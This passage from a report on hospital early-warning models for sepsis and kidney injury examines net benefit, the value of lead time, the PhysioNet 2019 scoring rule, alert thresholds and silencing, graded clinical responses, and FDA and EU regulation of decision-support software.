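| 10% | 3.4 | 9.8 | −78.5 |
| 20% | −22.6 | 0.0 | −213.3 |

The lower alert threshold is better if staff would act at a risk below about 5%, and the higher one is better above that. Dutta and colleagues also found that the model had a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alerts do little harm. Its PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. Do and colleagues found a modest net benefit at low threshold probabilities in Boston and a limited one in Berlin.

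The net benefit formula does not include lead time, so a correct alert 10 minutes before onset counts as much as one 20 hours before. A longer look-ahead window can raise the net benefit even when staff receive the same alerts at the same times. In the earlier invented example of 100 alerts in 1,000 predictions, 4 alerts were right within 4 hours and 15 were right within 24. With p at 5%, lengthening the window from 4 to 24 hours raises the net benefit per 1,000 predictions from −1.1 to 10.5.

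### How much more an earlier warning must be worth

To include time, a hospital can compare the benefit per case caught, b, with the sensitivity, S. If an earlier and a later warning produce the same number of false alerts, the earlier one is better only if

b(early) ÷ b(late) > S(late) ÷ S(early).

If warning earlier lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, then by the bell-curve formula, at 95% specificity, the system catches 9.7 of 30 cases instead of 17.0. To keep the total benefit the same, each patient it still catches must benefit about 1.7 times as much. If the AUROC falls to 0.70, each must benefit about 3.1 times as much.

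The sensitivities implied by earlier results give a rough estimate of how much more a longer warning must help each patient to make up for catching fewer of them. For sepsis at the West Virginia hospital, a warning 48 hours ahead would have to help each patient about 3.0 times as much as one at onset. For kidney injury at Ilsan Hospital, a warning 72 hours ahead would have to help about 2.3 times as much as one at onset. For lung injury, a warning 48 hours ahead would have to help only about 1.2 times as much as one 12 hours ahead. The main obstacle to a longer warning for lung injury is therefore the lack of a drug that clearly prevents it, rather than accuracy, and the extra day and a half may add nothing.

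The benefit per case also depends on how often staff act on the alerts. If the benefit of antibiotics is proportional to the time gained, giving them four hours earlier instead of two doubles the benefit, which is enough to offset a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80. But if staff act on early alerts only half as often, because the patients still look well, the time gained would have to grow about 3.5 times, from two hours to seven, to offset the same fall.

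A hospital could lower the alert threshold to keep catching 17 of the 30 cases, instead of holding the number of false alerts constant, but it would then get more false alerts. The table shows how many times larger the benefit per case must be under each approach, where p is the threshold probability for the later warning.

| AUROC of the earlier warning | Same false alerts | Same cases caught, p = 5% | Same cases caught, p = 20% |
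|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

A hospital is better off accepting more false alerts when the response is a quick check, but limiting them when the response is expensive or risky, even though it will miss more cases.

### The PhysioNet scoring rule

The scoring in the 2019 PhysioNet challenge took timing into account. Each entry had to predict sepsis or no sepsis for every hour of every intensive-care stay, and each prediction gained or lost points (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020, *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*).

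For a patient who develops sepsis, the reward for an alert rises from zero at 12 hours before onset to 1 point at six hours before, then falls back to zero at three hours after. Failing to alert carries no penalty until six hours before onset, after which the penalty grows to 2 points at three hours after onset. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) gives a penalty of 0.05 points for an alert more than 12 hours before onset, the same as for an alert on a patient who never develops sepsis.

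| Hour being scored | Alert | No alert | Gain from alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Any hour, patient without sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The organisers added up the points and rescaled the total so that a perfect entry scored 1 and an entry that never raised an alert scored 0.

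These weights contain several assumptions. At six hours before onset, the reward for a correct alert is 20 times the penalty for a false one, which corresponds to a threshold probability of about 5%. The reward peaks at six hours, but the gain from alerting rather than not alerting keeps growing until three hours after onset, so the rule puts more weight on catching sepsis late than on catching it early. Onset in the challenge was often when a doctor ordered cultures or antibiotics, so entries could earn points for alerts about patients whom staff were already treating.

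The rule also favors alerts that stay on. An entry that alerted every hour from 12 hours before onset to three hours after would earn 7.5 points for that patient. One that alerted only once, six hours before onset, would score −9, only one point better than never alerting (−10). A nurse who had acted on the single alert would see little difference between the two entries.

In a conference paper with the same title, Reyna, Josef and colleagues list the best results from the 104 teams. The winner scored 0.360 overall, with 0.433 and 0.434 at the two hospital systems that had supplied the training data. At a third system, whose data no team had seen, it scored −0.123. All five top teams scored below zero there, which is worse than a system that never raised an alert. Of the 77 final entries examined in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020), 70 had scored above zero on both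 sets of training data.

The rule can also lead to alerts much earlier than intended. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), whose entry came sixth with a score of 0.332, tested their model at its best-scoring threshold on held-out patients from the two familiar hospital systems. It flagged 45% of the patients who never developed sepsis. For those who did, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, well outside the rewarded window. The researchers attribute this to the rule's weights. The hour of onset counts 33 times as much as an hour more than 12 hours before it, so a model loses little by giving a vulnerable patient a high risk score for the whole stay. Of 407 patients with sepsis, 283 had a higher risk score 15 hours before onset than at onset.

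Reyna and colleagues say that each hospital system can choose its own time points and weights. A system that plans medication reviews might put the peak at 24 hours and raise the penalty for alerts in the last hour, when a review would come too late. Do and colleagues describe a later contest on sepsis in children that used a simpler rule, ranking entries by the share of cases they caught without exceeding a set false-alarm rate. That rule matches the break-even calculation with equal false alerts, but it uses a single prediction at admission, so it can't reward an earlier warning later in the stay.

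### Setting the threshold and the window

The alert threshold is the easiest setting to change, and its best value differs between groups of patients in the same hospital. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 across all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. At 18, the model caught 69% of the sepsis cases in the emergency group with a PPV of 19.5%, but it flagged 36% of the group's patients. A hospital-wide threshold of 9 would have flagged even more of them.

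Thresholds also don't transfer well between hospitals. In the PhysioNet challenge, entries with a high AUROC at the familiar hospital systems tended to have a high one at the unfamiliar system too, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The correlation was close to zero for the challenge's scoring rule, which depends on the threshold. The entries probably still ranked the new patients in a broadly similar order but raised alerts at the wrong cut-off. Similarly, the Epic sites needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

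Evaluating a trained model on a different look-ahead window doesn't change when its alerts arrive. It affects patients only if the hospital uses the results to reset the alert threshold or retrain the model. Do and colleagues trained their network for a six-hour window, but it performed best on shorter ones. A hospital that wants a day's notice therefore needs a lower threshold or a model trained for a 24-hour window, and has to check when the first alerts arrive in either case.

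### Silencing repeat alerts

Many hospitals suppress further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first. Do and colleagues simulated this with a threshold that flagged 80% of the hours in the six-hour window before sepsis. The table gives alerts per patient per hour.

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, no silencing | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Boston, 4-hour silencing | 0.18 | 0.06 |
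| Berlin, no silencing | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Berlin, 4-hour silencing | 0.18 | 0.14 |

In a Berlin unit with 20 patients who never develop sepsis, silencing would cut false alerts from 264 a day to about 67, which is still almost three an hour. Silencing also did little to make the alerts more selective, since Berlin patients with sepsis triggered about 1.3 times as many alerts as the others with or without it. When Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of silencing for the second Epic model, the number of alerts also fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low.

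Silencing alerts can also hide an important warning. Tuttle and colleagues found that eight hours of muting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 in the Boston-area hospitals. Alerts there were most common just after arrival and most sepsis cases began soon afterwards, so muting would have covered the most important hours for many patients.

The two results are compatible, because Do and colleagues counted alerts while Tuttle and colleagues measured discrimination. Silencing may also do less harm than the fall in AUROC suggests. It never removes a patient's first alert, so the system still flags the same patients. Staff do lose the reminder, which matters little if a nurse responds to the first alert by watching the patient closely for eight hours. The loss could be serious if the nurse finds nothing and moves on, which is more likely when the first alert comes earlier. A hospital could allow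 a new alert during the silent period if the score rises much further, though neither study tested this.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes another approach, in which the system issues a silent warning each time the score crosses its threshold and alerts staff only after a set number of warnings within a set number of hours. Clinicians can adjust both numbers. Requiring repeated warnings filters out brief spikes but shortens the lead time. If the system scores patients hourly and needs three warnings, the alert comes at least two hours after the first crossing. The second Epic model's median lead time in the Boston-area hospitals was only two hours.

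### Matching the response to the lead time

A warning a day ahead calls for different actions than one four hours ahead, and a hospital can plan a different response to each.

| Warning | Possible response | Cost of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 hours | A pharmacist reviews drugs that can harm the kidneys, and the team checks fluids and planned procedures | A few minutes away from the bedside |
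| About 12 hours | Staff add the patient to a watchlist, take vital signs more often and repeat blood tests | Extra nursing time and some disturbed sleep |
| About 4 hours | A nurse or doctor examines the patient and takes cultures if there are signs of infection | An interruption, and possibly unneeded tests |
| Signs of infection with organ failure | Antibiotics and fluids | Side effects and drug resistance |

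Treatment trials can help set p for each row. In the largest trial of the kidney care bundle, moderate or severe injury was about 35% less common with the bundle. If staff would treat up to 50 patients to prevent one such injury, the bundle is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1 ÷ (50 × 0.35), or about 6%. Several of the kidney models described earlier have a PPV well above that, although they predict different severities over different windows.

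The same reasoning is a case against giving antibiotics based on an alert alone. By the earlier estimate, starting antibiotics two hours sooner saves about one life per 125 patients with sepsis. At a PPV of 16%, staff would have to treat about 800 flagged patients to save one life. About 670 of them would not develop sepsis, and at the higher of the two published rates of side effects, about 135 would have an adverse event.

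A bedside check between the alert and the treatment improves these odds. Wong and colleagues recommend team huddles or bedside nurse screens for this purpose. If a nurse's check confirmed 80% of the correct alerts in the invented example and cleared 80% of the false ones, about 34 of the 115 flagged patients would go on to a doctor, and 43% of those would develop sepsis. If the alert came so early that the check confirmed only 40% of the true cases, that share would drop to 27%, and the check would wrongly clear most of the true cases. Early alerts therefore need a response that doesn't depend on visible signs, such as a drug review or a second check some hours later.

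No trial described here compared graded responses with a single type of alert, so the evidence is indirect. Alerts that gave someone a specific task, such as the pharmacist message for sepsis or the list of harmful drugs for kidney injury, changed care more clearly than the Yale pop-up, which only showed a diagnosis.

### Unfamiliar patients and local retraining

A system can also leave patients unscored when their records are too sparse or too unlike its training data. COMPOSER, the sepsis model used in San Diego, labels such patients as indeterminate. The PhysioNet results show why this can be sensible, since giving no warnings at all would have scored higher than the best entries at the unfamiliar hospital system.

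However, Epic's advice to disregard early scores without a blood count left up to 30% of sepsis cases without a usable warning. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how reliably they can take and process a blood count in the first hour, so a hospital could get usable warnings for some of those cases by speeding up its laboratory instead of changing its software.

When a model ranks patients poorly at a new site, as happened at the Berlin hospitals, the usual remedy is to retrain it on local data. Resetting the threshold can't help, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

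The evidence for retraining is encouraging but indirect. The locally trained model that Dutta and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.84 to 0.88 in the vendor's tests. But none of the studies compared the standard and retrained versions of v2 on the same patients, and retraining on records from after the alerts began can make a model worse.

### Rules for time-critical alerts

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision rather than direct it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

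The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published new guidance on these criteria in January 2026. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion. People rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to weigh other information, so a professional can't properly review an urgent recommendation. According to the National Law Review, at least one passage in the guidance still treats urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, possibly by mistake.

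The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sends an alert, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to spot deterioration.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from a few standard measurements, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. An alert with a longer look-ahead window could still be regulated, however.

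The FDA has authorised at least one AI tool for predicting sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis. It estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, but it doesn't guarantee 24 hours' warning. The tool is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, so it helps doctors judge that suspicion rather than alerting them to patients they have overlooked.

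The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires review by an independent body. It is class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert could plausibly fall into either higher class, depending on its stated purpose. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need independent review. Neither the American guidance nor the European regulation sets a minimum lead time or PPV, so manufacturers and hospitals make those choices.
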